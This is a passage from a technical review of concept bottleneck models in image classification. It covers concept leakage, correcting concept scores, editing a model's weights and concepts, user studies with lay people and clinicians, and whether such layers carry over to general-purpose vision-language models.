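These results are good evidence that a leaky model can be editable, but they provide less evidence about whether it is auditable. The leaky model was right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the other model was wrong, presumably because of its 500 unlabelled values. A user who reads the 22 scores can't see what those values contributed. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't settle this, since hundreds of smaller weights can add up to more than those five.

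Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But such a model's decision does follow from its listed scores, even if those scores are not enough to determine the true species. The user has to choose between a fuller explanation of a less accurate decision and a partial explanation of a more accurate one.

Another of his experiments shows that editing works without a bottleneck. He applied the extra training term to 22 neurons of an ordinary network, with no concept error and with other neurons still feeding the classifier. The network learned to respond to corrections of those neurons. Therefore, a good response to edits is not evidence that all the information passes through the visible scores.

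### f-CBM, a model for images and text

Moreau and colleagues try to reduce leakage while keeping most of the accuracy. Their model, f-CBM, classifies an image together with a text, and its concept layer computes the scores from CLIP's vectors for both. They test it mainly on the sports, music, food and technology categories of N24News, a collection of news articles with photographs.

The model has two new parts. One is a leakage loss, which is the CTL fraction squared:

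((I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))².

Squaring the difference means training also penalises a score that reveals less about the class than the true concept does. To calculate the loss, the team estimates a smooth distribution of each score within each class. Sorting the scores into bins would be simpler, but a tiny change in a score usually leaves it in the same bin, so the loss would not show which way to adjust it.

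The other new part is a more flexible final classifier, a single layer of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. Each concept's contribution to a class follows a learned curve made of short straight pieces, instead of the single straight line used in a weighted sum, and the classifier adds up the heights of the curves. In the sports category, the curve for "athletic performance" rises and then levels off, so raising an already high score adds little. A user can still inspect each concept's curve separately. In an experiment on N24News, this layer reduced task leakage by 30 percent, and the leakage loss reduced it by 73 percent, with almost no change in accuracy.

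The table compares f-CBM with three other designs, all using the smaller of two CLIP backbones. CT-CBM selects concepts that are easy to detect and uses a direct path around them, which it removes after training. The bird task uses 15 of the 200 CUB species.

| Model | N24News: accuracy | N24News: task leakage | 15 bird species: accuracy | 15 bird species: task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a bottleneck | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
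| Independent training | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
| Label-free | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On the news articles, f-CBM removed nearly all of the measured leakage and lost less than one point of accuracy. On the birds, it was the most accurate concept model but scored 12 points below CLIP without a bottleneck. Moreau and colleagues claim that f-CBM beats every other method on leakage "by a large margin" on all datasets and backbones, but their results contradict this. On the birds, its leakage was only 0.003 lower than CT-CBM's. With the larger backbone, its leakage was 0.045, higher than the 0.025 of independent training. f-CBM's low CTL is also less impressive because the model is trained to minimise nearly the same quantity.

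The intervention test is a more independent check. Moreau and colleagues replaced predicted concept scores with the "true" values on N24News, one concept after another. Only f-CBM became consistently more accurate. CT-CBM got worse, the label-free model hardly changed, and the independently trained model improved at first and then slipped slightly. Leakage explains only part of this pattern, because the label-free model and CT-CBM had almost the same CTL but responded differently. Label-free scores don't have to match the scale of their labels, so the inserted values may have been on the wrong scale for that model's classifier.

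The "true" values also come from models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, proposed the 195 news concepts. A large version of CLIP scored each photograph against them, a separate text model scored each article's abstract, and the team added the two scores. No person checked whether a photograph showed, for example, a championship. The gains therefore show that f-CBM responds well to the values it was trained to predict, which may differ from the values a person would enter.

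The leakage measure has the same weakness. It counts only the class information in the concept scores that is not already in the "true" values, but those values are CLIP's similarity scores, which can also contain hidden information about the class. If CLIP rates "championships" slightly higher for music photographs than for food photographs, f-CBM can copy that difference without affecting its CTL.

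The bird results also depend on models. The team replaced the yes-or-no attributes in CUB with similarity scores from a version of CLIP trained on those attributes. CUB has no texts, so the team generated a description of each bird from its labelled attributes, then reworded it with a paraphrasing model. So the input text already states many of the concepts that f-CBM is supposed to detect.

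## Does correcting the layer correct the output?

In the example with two bird species, correcting the "yellow belly" score changed the prediction from B to A. The standard experiment makes such corrections across a whole test set. A program replaces one or more predicted concept scores per image with the values from the dataset's labels, runs the final classifier again and records the accuracy. It repeats this with more scores until all of them match the labels. The result is a curve of accuracy against the number of concepts replaced.

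### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested this on their X-ray and bird models. For the X-rays, they corrected the ten clinical features in a fixed order they had chosen using separate validation images. Correcting only two features lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on the four-grade scale.

The independently trained model had the smallest error when all ten features were corrected, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction. Its final classifier was the only one trained on true concept values, which are what a correction supplies.

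The benefit of corrections also depended on the type of final classifier. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small network with a weighted sum, the X-ray models were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped them less. They could not explain why. This is awkward for anyone who wants a model that users can both read and correct, because the weighted sum is the version a user can read.

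On the bird images, the team corrected related attributes as a group, so a single answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour scores. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They corrected the groups in random order, and many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in the photograph.

### Which concept to correct first

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares random order with several rules for choosing which concept to correct next. The simplest rule starts with the concept whose score is most uncertain, or closest to 0.5. On the birds, correcting 20 concepts in random order lowered the error by less than 4 percentage points, while this rule lowered it by more than 16. The table shows how many corrections it took to halve the error.

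| Order | Single concepts (of 112) | Groups of related concepts (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 11 |
| Most uncertain first | 12 | 7 |

Correcting the most uncertain score first works poorly when the model is confidently wrong. In the example with two species, the scores were 0.9 for the black crown, 0.1 for the yellow belly and 0.8 for the striped chest. The user would check the chest first because its score is closest to 0.5, although the mistake was in the belly score.

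Another rule estimates how much each correction could change the prediction. For every concept, the program sets the score to 0 and then to 1, measures how far the class probabilities move each time, and weights the two changes by how likely each value is. If a softmax turns the example's totals into probabilities, the expected change is about 0.07 for the belly, 0.04 for the chest and almost 0 for the crown. The rule picks the belly because a yellow belly, though unlikely according to the model, would reverse the prediction.

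The expected-change rule did best on SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs with 22 concepts, though its lead over random order was smaller than the gains on the bird images. No rule was best everywhere. Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed number of corrections helps more when it is shared across a batch of images, so that difficult images can get more corrections than easy ones.

Correcting concepts in a good order cannot make up for concepts missing from the layer. Correcting every concept reduced the error to 0 percent on the bird dataset but left it at about 29 percent on SkinCon. In artificial data where the layer lacked half of the relevant concepts, about 13 percent of the predictions were still wrong after every concept in the layer had been corrected.

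### Which value to enter

Correcting concepts can also make the output worse. On SkinCon, corrections raised the error of every sequentially or jointly trained model, regardless of the rule used to select which concepts to correct. Shin and colleagues suspect leakage, because replacing a predicted score with the true value erases any hidden information the score carried.

The scale of the new value is another possible cause, because a value outside the range the classifier received in training can affect the output unpredictably. Koh and colleagues entered percentiles that stay within this range, but they also tried a jointly trained bird model whose classifier received probabilities between 0 and 1. Corrections worked better in this model, and a user could enter 0 or 1 directly. However, its error before correction was 22.4 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for the version with raw scores.

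Sometimes a concept's correct value is unknown because the relevant part of the bird is hidden. A common practice is to set such concepts to zero. Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. If a Black Tern's wings are out of view, the classifier treats a 0 for "black wings" as meaning that the wings are not black. The remedy is to leave the model's score unchanged, as Koh and colleagues did for parts that were not visible.

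### Related concepts left unchanged

Suppose a user raises "yellow belly" to 1.0 but leaves "white belly" at 0.9. The classifier receives a combination that no bird in its training data had, and the uncorrected score may still push it towards the wrong species.

Correcting concepts in groups solves this when the values exclude each other. It also takes fewer questions, because each answer supplies several values. In the table above, halving the error in random order took 43 single corrections but only 11 grouped ones. A group contains four concepts on average, so 11 groups amount to about 44 values, and 7 groups to about 28. Shin and colleagues found that groups are generally less effective than single corrections for the same number of replaced values, because related concepts provide overlapping information.

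Groups don't cover looser relations, such as the one between bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The model of Havasi and colleagues can account for these because it predicts concepts in sequence, so a corrected value can influence later concepts. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, list three more methods, all from 2024, that pass a correction on to related concepts. Such methods save the user work, but they can spread a mistake from one concept to several.

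### Images unlike the training data

Corrections should be especially useful when an image, such as a noisy X-ray, is poor but a person can still interpret it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that many recent models respond badly to corrections on such images.

For each concept, the concept embedding model (CEM) calculates two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. These vectors can carry details that the concept list omits, which makes the model more accurate. Correcting a concept selects the right vector, but that vector still contains details of the image. If the image is unusual, those details give the classifier input unlike anything it was trained on. This problem is called leakage poisoning.

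The team added random specks to the test images and corrected every concept. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 89.3 percent accuracy on both clean and noisy images, because the corrections replaced all the information it had taken from the image. The concept embedding model (CEM) reached 90.6 percent on clean images but only about 75 percent on noisy ones.

The proposed remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a part that is the same for all images and a part that depends on the image:

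vector = shared part + (1 − H(p)) × image part.

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability p. At p = 0.5, H is 1 and the image part disappears. At p = 0.9, H is 0.47, so 53 percent of the image part remains. Concept predictions tend to be more uncertain on unfamiliar images, so the model relies more on the shared part for them. Training also randomly removes image parts, so the classifier learns to work without them.

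On CelebA, with 256 classes and six concepts, correcting every concept raised MixCEM's accuracy from 11.8 to 62.5 percent on noisy images and from 35.5 to 69.2 percent on clean ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report MixCEM's largest advantage over CEM, up to about 48 percent after corrections, on animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts.

The MixCEM paper also proposes a minimum standard for corrections: after a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only the corrected values. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, but it fell short on CIFAR-10 and for part of the CelebA curve, which the paper attributes to unreliable concept labels. The design also depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images. If the model is confidently wrong, most of the image part still reaches the classifier.

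Koh and colleagues created TravelingBirds to test changes in background rather than noise. Each species appears against one type of background in training and another in the test. An ordinary network got 62.7 percent of the test birds wrong, compared with 48.2 percent for a jointly trained concept model. When the models had fewer concepts and all of them were corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than IntCEM, a version of CEM trained to respond to corrections.

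### Correctors who make mistakes

A layer that responds to correct values will usually respond to wrong ones too. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests both with its model, LDCBM. LDCBM lost more accuracy than CEM when all concept values were wrong. With correct values, LDCBM responded similarly to an ordinary concept bottleneck model on two of the datasets. The paper treats the larger loss as a good sign because it means the prediction depends more on the values a user can change, but this dependence is also a risk when a user enters wrong values.

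Pugnana and colleagues address this by training the model to decide when to ask a person. Each wrong answer costs 1, whether it comes from the model or the person, and asking costs an additional λ. If the model has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about a concept and the person has a 10 percent chance, asking is worthwhile only if

λ + 0.10 < 0.30,

so λ must be below 0.20. The model can ask about individual concepts, about the class, or about both, and it learns from examples where the person tends to be right.

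In one example, a person answered the model's queries about five of the 112 concepts for a photograph of a sharp-tailed sparrow. Grass covered part of the bird's underparts, and its back was barely visible. Not all the answers were correct, but together they changed the prediction from a wrong species to the right one.

Across the whole bird dataset, asking about concepts brought no clear benefit. The team simulated imperfect human answers from the uncertainty the original annotators recorded. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9 percent, and the full model named the birds about as well as a version that could ask only about the species. When the penalty for asking was low, both reached nearly 100 percent species accuracy, but only because they passed almost every photograph to a simulated expert who always knew the species.

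The results were better on a version of CIFAR-10 with 16 concepts too broad to distinguish a deer from a cat. When there was no penalty for asking a simulated person for help, the full model reached 98.4 percent accuracy and still classified 82 percent of the images itself. Accuracy was 91.9 percent when it could ask only about the class and 90.7 percent when it could ask only about concepts. With a high penalty, it rarely asked and scored 82.9 percent. The simulated person made no mistakes about concepts in this test, so the bird results are better evidence of how much fallible correctors can help.

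### Reusing a correction

These corrections are all interventions, so they affect only the current image. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) makes corrections last beyond that image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the approach as a memory of interventions, and Pugnana and colleagues as using interventions as labels for continual learning.

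Any such memory needs a way to identify the images an old correction applies to. Suppose a system stores the features of a shaded photograph with the correction "yellow belly = 1.0", and applies it to new photographs with similar features. This helps if the next bird also has a yellow belly. But if the features are similar mainly because of the shade, the system will give a white-bellied bird the same score. Unlike an intervention on a single image, a stored correction can therefore cause new mistakes in images that nobody has checked.

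### Changing a weight

A model edit can also change the final classifier. This is easy in post-hoc concept models, such as those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, because the classifier is a sparse weighted sum. If a class depends on a concept it shouldn't, such as the background, the user can set that concept's weight to zero.

In the example with two species, "striped chest" had a weight of 2.0 for species B and led to the wrong prediction. If the user sets this weight to zero, B's total falls from 1.95 to 0.35. Species A now has the higher total, at 1.5, so the model labels the photograph correctly.

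A bird that really is species B might score 0.9 for the black crown, 0 for the yellow belly and 1.0 for the striped chest. Before the edit, its totals are 1.4 for A and 2.45 for B. After the edit, its total for B drops to 0.45, and the model labels it A. The edit corrected one photograph by removing the main evidence for species B. Editing a weight makes sense only if the weight itself is wrong. Here the original mistake was in the belly score, so an intervention was the better tool.

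In the hybrid version of the post-hoc model, even a justified edit may not correct the output, because the background can still affect the prediction through the path that bypasses the bottleneck.

### Adding and replacing concepts with OpenCBM

In *Explain via Any Concept*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) let users choose the concepts after training. Their model, OpenCBM, begins as an ordinary image classifier. Training moves each image's features towards the average CLIP features of its class, so that CLIP's text vectors become meaningful directions in the classifier's feature space.

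The finished classifier has one vector v of weights per class. A user supplies k phrases, CLIP turns them into vectors t₁ to tₖ, and the program looks for the numbers α that make

v = α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + … + αₖtₖ + R

with the smallest possible remainder R. Each α is the weight of a phrase for that class. Adding, removing or replacing a phrase means solving this problem again, which doesn't require training a new network.

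OpenCBM identified 83.3 percent of the birds in CUB correctly, compared with 79.9 percent for an ordinary network of the same type and 74.3 percent for the label-free model. Tan and colleagues obtain the full performance by keeping R in the calculation. With R included, the sum always equals v, whichever phrases the user chooses, so replacing "yellowish belly" with "long black tail" would change the explanation but none of the predictions.

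The choice of phrases affects the output only when R is left out. To test this, the team sampled phrases at random from the roughly 10,000 that LaBo uses for birds.

| Number of phrases | Accuracy without the remainder |
|---|---|
| 500 | 44.1% |
| 600 | 61.1% |
| 800 | 64.0% |
| 1,000 | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 82.9% |

More phrases clearly help, but this doesn't show that the classifier uses their meanings. Enough random directions can also reproduce a classifier, as Srivastava and colleagues proved for concept scores. In another test, accuracy on the Yellow-breasted Chat rose from 50 to 94.4 percent when the number of phrases per species increased from three to five. The new phrases included "beautiful yellow color", but also "blue iris" and "legs are covered in black hair". Since the program recalculates all the weights together, the rise can't be attributed to any one phrase.

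OpenCBM can also remove a concept without a list of the others, by subtracting the part of each class vector that points in the concept's direction. For example, if a class vector is (3, 4) and the concept's vector is (1, 0), the new class vector is (0, 4). This changes the predictions. Tan and colleagues tested it by removing the name of each of the 200 species in turn. On average, accuracy for the named species fell in 173.6 cases and did not fall in the other 26 or so.

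Removing "Sooty Albatross" sharply lowered accuracy on that bird, but it also changed accuracy on several of the 20 species the team plotted, raising it for some and lowering it for others. This happens because the text vectors of similar birds point in similar directions. A user who removes "sky" to stop a model from relying on backgrounds would therefore need to recheck every class. Tan and colleagues suggest this use, but their tests show only that removal can lower accuracy where it should. They did not show that it can repair a biased model.

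### What the corrector knows and pays

The standard experiment takes its corrections from a dataset, which simulates an expert who knows the true value of every concept and costs nothing to consult. For the birds, these values are also unusually informative because Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, based on a majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings". Correcting all 112 concepts therefore gives the model a standard description of the species, much as adding a class's top phrase to a caption did for CaBM.

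Shin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the labels of the individual photographs. Corrections made in random order, or starting with the most uncertain score, no longer lowered the error. Even when the program used the true values to find the worst mistakes first, the error began to rise after about ten corrections. Most Black Terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. With majority labels, the model could identify these few birds correctly only if their underparts were labeled black. A user who enters what the photograph shows could therefore make the prediction worse.

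The X-ray labels describe individual images, so they avoid this problem. But most come from a single radiologist and may contain that person's errors.

Correcting concepts also takes time. Shin and colleagues calculated from CUB's records that labelling a concept took about 0.7 seconds, while running the whole model took about 0.02. At this rate, the 12 corrections that halved the error with the uncertainty rule would take about 8 seconds per photograph, and the 43 needed in random order would take about 30. Both times are probably too low, because the 0.7 seconds comes from dividing the time for a group of related concepts by the number of concepts in it. Specialist labelling is more demanding, and Debole and colleagues note that expert labels are often unavailable. A radiologist who had to supply all ten features of a knee X-ray would have little use for the model's grade, since radiologists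 assign the grade from those same features.

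## Do people decide better when they can inspect and edit the layer?

A person has to find the layer's mistakes before correcting them, unlike a program that takes its corrections from a dataset. Studies with people provide some evidence that seeing the concepts helps them decide better, and much less evidence that editing the concepts does.

### Two experiments with 705 people

Bogani and colleagues ran two online experiments in which 705 participants made 6,959 classifications. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people classified photographs of two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow.

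Each participant had one of four levels of support. Some worked alone, and some saw only the model's label. A third group also saw six concepts, in blue if the model had detected them and in grey if it hadn't. The fourth group could also click on these concepts to switch them on or off, and the model then recalculated its label. Everyone classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

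| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

Someone who simply copied the model would have scored 80 percent, so even the best groups beat the model by only three points.

On the emails, all three kinds of support helped, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The concepts made a difference mainly when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw the concepts were correct 68 percent of the time, against 55 percent for people who saw only the label, a difference that was barely significant. Unaided participants did about as well on these emails as people who saw the concepts, so the concepts seem to have offset the effect of a wrong label without making people more accurate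 than they would have been alone.

On the birds, both groups with concepts did significantly better than unaided participants, while the group with only the label did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label group. The bird task also showed no protection against wrong labels. Judging from the rounded percentages, unaided participants were right roughly 70 percent of the time on the two images the model misclassified, compared with 50 to 55 percent for people who saw the label alone or with fixed concepts, and 60 percent for people with editable concepts.

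The concept groups also had an advantage in their instructions, which described the six features and stated which species each one indicated. The other groups saw only three example photographs per species. A participant could have identified the birds from the feature list and ignored the model. A group with the list but no model would have shown how much of the benefit came from the list.

### Which concepts people edited

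| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Average edits per person, out of 60 concepts shown | 6.87 | 9.62 |
| Share of wrong concepts edited | 22% | 33% |
| Share of right concepts edited | 9% | 5% |
| People who never edited | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy on items with an edit | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without an edit | 83% | 79% |

People targeted the model's mistakes when editing but left most of them unchanged. Judging from the figures, even those who edited at least once changed only about half of the wrong bird concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts.

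Some of the "wrong" email concepts may have been a matter of opinion. When two of the researchers labelled the emails independently, they agreed on only 74 percent of the concepts, compared with 90 percent for the birds. The email concepts included "operational tone" and "update notification", which are harder to judge than whether a bird has a striped chest.

Some bird concepts were also shown to participants under names that did not match what the model had learned. The model had learned from labels for a brown crown and a yellow nape, but participants saw the names "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow". Bogani and colleagues describe this as a slight revision to make the names clearer, but a crest is not a colour, and the nape is the back of the neck. A participant who looked for a crest and found none was therefore judging a different feature from the one the model had learned.

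### Did editing cause the improvement?

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the editing function.

The first two conditions come from comparing the experiments. Unaided accuracy was similar in both, but people gave the highest confidence rating to 25 percent of the emails and only 12 percent of the birds. The bird task therefore felt harder, but it also had clearer concepts, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

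In the third condition, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent when the team excluded the 30 people who never edited a bird concept. That was significantly above the label group's 79 percent. But the team excluded less active people from this group only, and judging from these averages, those people scored about 77 percent. If careful people both edit more and classify better, excluding the others would raise the average even if editing had no effect.

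The team acknowledges this problem but doubts that it explains the whole result, because removing inactive people from the email experiment brought no comparable improvement. The supplement does show a smaller improvement there. Removing inactive people raised the odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided participants on the emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times on the birds. Self-selection could therefore account for a good part of the gain.

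Comparing each person's own answers gives better evidence. People who edited concepts were more accurate on the birds whose concepts they edited than on the other birds, and differences in diligence between people can't explain that. But they chose which birds to edit, and may have chosen those whose features they could see most clearly. An experiment could settle this by requiring a random half of the participants to check every concept before answering.

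Participants were randomly assigned either to a group that could edit the concepts or to one that saw fixed concepts, so the fair comparison is between everyone in each group. On the birds, the group that could edit scored 83 percent and the other group scored 82 percent. Both groups scored 83 percent on the emails. There is therefore no clear evidence that the option to edit improved decisions.

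The active users seem to have gained at least as much from accepting the model's good advice as from rejecting its bad advice. Their accuracy rose from 89 to 91 percent on the eight birds in ten that the model got right, which adds about 1.6 points to their total score. It rose from 60 to 65 percent on the two that the model got wrong, which adds about 1 point. Their significant lead over the label group was also on birds the model got right. Bogani and colleagues attribute the higher score mainly to better resistance to the model's errors, based on the rise from 60 to 65 percent.

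Random assignment was also imperfect in the bird experiment. The team excluded 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 of them from the unaided group, and assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups to make up the shortfall. An analysis of only the first 400 recruits gave the same results. If the exclusions left unusually attentive people in the unaided group, the experiment may have understated the benefit of support.

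### Confidence and trust

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on decisions with AI, separates trust, which is usually self-reported, from reliance, which shows in people's decisions. It also distinguishes over-reliance (following wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting good advice).

In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, support did not affect confidence on the emails. On the birds, people who could edit the concepts were more confident than unaided people: their median rating was 4, compared with 3, on a scale from 0 to 6. No other difference between groups was significant.

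Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups that used it. In both experiments, however, people who edited gave lower ratings than the label group to one of the eight questionnaire items, the statement that the system could do the task better than a novice. The statement was true for the birds in the experiment, on which the model scored 80 percent and unaided participants 73 percent. Seeing the model's mistakes may have made the people who edited too sceptical.

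In a further analysis of the bird photographs, each wrong concept lowered the odds that people would follow a correct label by about 28 percent when they could only read the concepts, but had almost no effect when they could edit them. The difference between the groups was significant, but neither trend was significant on its own, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts. The result fits the idea that editing lets people repair a mistake instead of dismissing the whole prediction, but that idea needs a larger test.

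### Clinicians and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a concept bottleneck model with 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts and was right on 70 percent of these images. Participants could change each concept with a slider.

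Seven of the 12 clinicians made edits, and they diagnosed 78.6 percent of the images correctly, compared with 78.0 percent for the other five. Of the 93 edits, nearly half were attempts to explore how the model responded rather than simple corrections, and only 14 changed the model's prediction. The edits generally made the concept values more accurate but not the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model and the clinicians gave weight to different concepts.

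On images they did not edit, the clinicians agreed with the model 82 percent of the time, although it was right only 70 percent of the time. On images they edited, they agreed with its first prediction 66 percent of the time. Furby and colleagues take this to suggest that editing reduces over-trust, but the clinicians may have edited the images on which they already disagreed with the model. The study had no unaided group, so nobody can tell how often the clinicians would have made the same mistakes alone.

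In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Showing them the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, significantly improved their choice of moves. With an accurate model, people chose the best move 91.0 percent of the time when they saw the concepts and 84.6 percent when they did not. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 percent. Only 23 of the 52 people who could edit the concepts did so, and editing brought no significant gain.

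Editing an attention map has produced a similar result. Furby and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues in which some people could choose which parts of an image a model should use. Those people and the people given fixed predictions were both about 73 percent accurate, with a difference of less than one percentage point.

Larger studies with clinicians have tested explanations but not edits. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations in dermatological terms raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI without explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on ordinary moles. An earlier paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024),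 reports that explanations also increased trust and confidence.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses another melanoma study, with less favourable results. Clinicians with explained AI scored 7.1 points higher than unaided clinicians but 3.3 points lower than the AI alone. With unexplained AI, they scored 8.4 points higher than unaided clinicians and 2.1 points lower than the AI alone.

### How many concepts people can use

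In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues asked 125 people which concepts they could see in a photograph and which of four scene types a model had predicted. Some participants saw example images instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Visible concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
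| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Longer concept lists took people more time and made them miss more concepts, without helping them identify the model's prediction. Participants knew that longer explanations matched the model more often, and 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts from a range of 4 to 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32, but this limit reflects what people preferred more than what they could do, because their ability to recognize concepts had already dropped between 8 and 16.

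Checking all 112 concepts in Koh and colleagues' bird model would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph at the speed people reached with 32 concepts. At the same speed, checking the 2,648 in M-CBM's ImageNet layer would take over an hour. Listing only the few concepts that contributed most makes a decision quicker to read but can hide the mistake. In the example with two bird species, such a list would leave out the wrong "yellow belly" score because it changed species B's total by only 0.1 points.

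Studies that give lay people six concepts can show whether users notice a visible mistake in a short list, but they are a poor guide to how auditors would search through hundreds of concepts. Auditors may also know the subject, have more time and compare many decisions. People also need training to use specialist concepts. *SketchXplain* (2026) omitted a timed experiment on skin lesions because its participants would have needed substantial training in the medical criteria.

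*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a process closer to a real audit. Clinical experts review a model's factors, the concepts assigned to each patient and the wrong predictions. They then meet with data scientists, who turn their comments into new prompts or code. An experiment with ten clickable items does not test this kind of lasting model edit by a team.

Neither of Bogani and colleagues' experiments tested concepts supplied by a vision-language model. The emails contained no images, and language models produced their concept labels. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025), which describes the email dataset, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the requested action, such as replying or opening an attachment, in 3,000 of the 3,300 original emails. The bird model used CLIP's image encoder, but its concept scores came from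 classifiers trained on CUB's species-level labels.

The bird experiment was also easier than normal use because the team kept only photographs that showed all six features and checked their labels by hand. People using a layer built from surrogate labels would encounter more mistakes and some concepts they could not check in a photograph.

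## Do the layers and their edits carry over to general-purpose models?

Most of the results so far come from models that identify birds, grade X-rays or describe one change between two photographs. General-purpose models answer questions about any image, usually in sentences. Whether bottleneck layers carry over to them depends on whether anyone can build the layer into the model, whether an edit made in a readable copy changes the original, and whether edits still work when the output is free text instead of a class.

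### Obstacles to TAB in LLaVA

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest adapting TAB to LLaVA, but some of the limitations they list would make this difficult. TAB can show an empty map because softmax can move all of its weight from the patches to the class token. The image encoders of current models, such as the one in LLaVA 1.5, often lack such a token. The patch weights would then have to add up to 1, so TAB's gate would always be fully open. If nothing in the image matters, the layer can at best spread the weight evenly, giving each of 256 patches about 0.4 percent.

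TAB also needs human-drawn boxes to locate changes accurately. The right box is obvious when a lamp has disappeared between two photographs, but for a question such as "Is this street safe for cycling?", annotators would first have to agree on which parts of the street are relevant.

The design raises two more difficulties, which Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues do not discuss. TAB passes on a single vector per photograph, while LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each patch and can attend to any of them as it generates text. TAB also computes its weights from the photographs alone. This suits a model that always does the same task, but LLaVA would get the same attention map for "What colour is the car?" and "How many people are waiting?" To avoid this, the attention layer would have to compute its queries from the question.

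A larger model can do worse than TAB at TAB's own task. After further training on Spot-the-Diff, LLaVA-1.5-13B had a BERTScore of 25.9, against 28.3 for TAB and 29.4 for CLIP4IDC. But OneDiff, a more general model for describing differences, beat TAB on another caption measure. These comparisons are between whole models, so they don't show how LLaVA would perform with a TAB layer.

### Concept layers that accept any class name

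Adding an ordinary concept layer to CLIP removes its ability to sort images into any classes a user can name, because the final classifier has fixed weights for a fixed list of classes. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) restore this ability with MM-CBM, which adds one concept layer to CLIP's image encoder and another to its text encoder while leaving CLIP itself unchanged.

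The image layer learns from yes-or-no labels produced by OWLv2, an object detector. The text layer learns from a separate language model's ratings of how closely each concept's name resembles a class name or caption. To compare a photograph with a text, MM-CBM sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the two scores for each concept, adds the products and adjusts for the lengths of the two score vectors. If "striped chest" scores 0.8 for the photograph and 0.9 for the text, it contributes 0.72 before the adjustment. The text's scores serve as the classifier's weights, so adding a new class requires only its name.

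Shi and colleagues trained MM-CBM on 12 million captioned images with a general list of 15,000 concepts, then applied it to datasets outside its training data. In a separate test, they trained it on each dataset individually and compared it with a linear probe on CLIP's features.

| Dataset | CLIP, unseen dataset | MM-CBM, unseen dataset | CLIP with probe | MM-CBM trained on dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
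| CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 75.7% | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet | 75.3% | 66.1% | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| Pet breeds | 93.5% | 76.6% | 95.1% | 91.2% |
| CUB | 62.3% | 36.3% | 84.5% | 75.0% |
| Mean of seven datasets | 79.1% | 69.2% | 89.5% | 85.5% |

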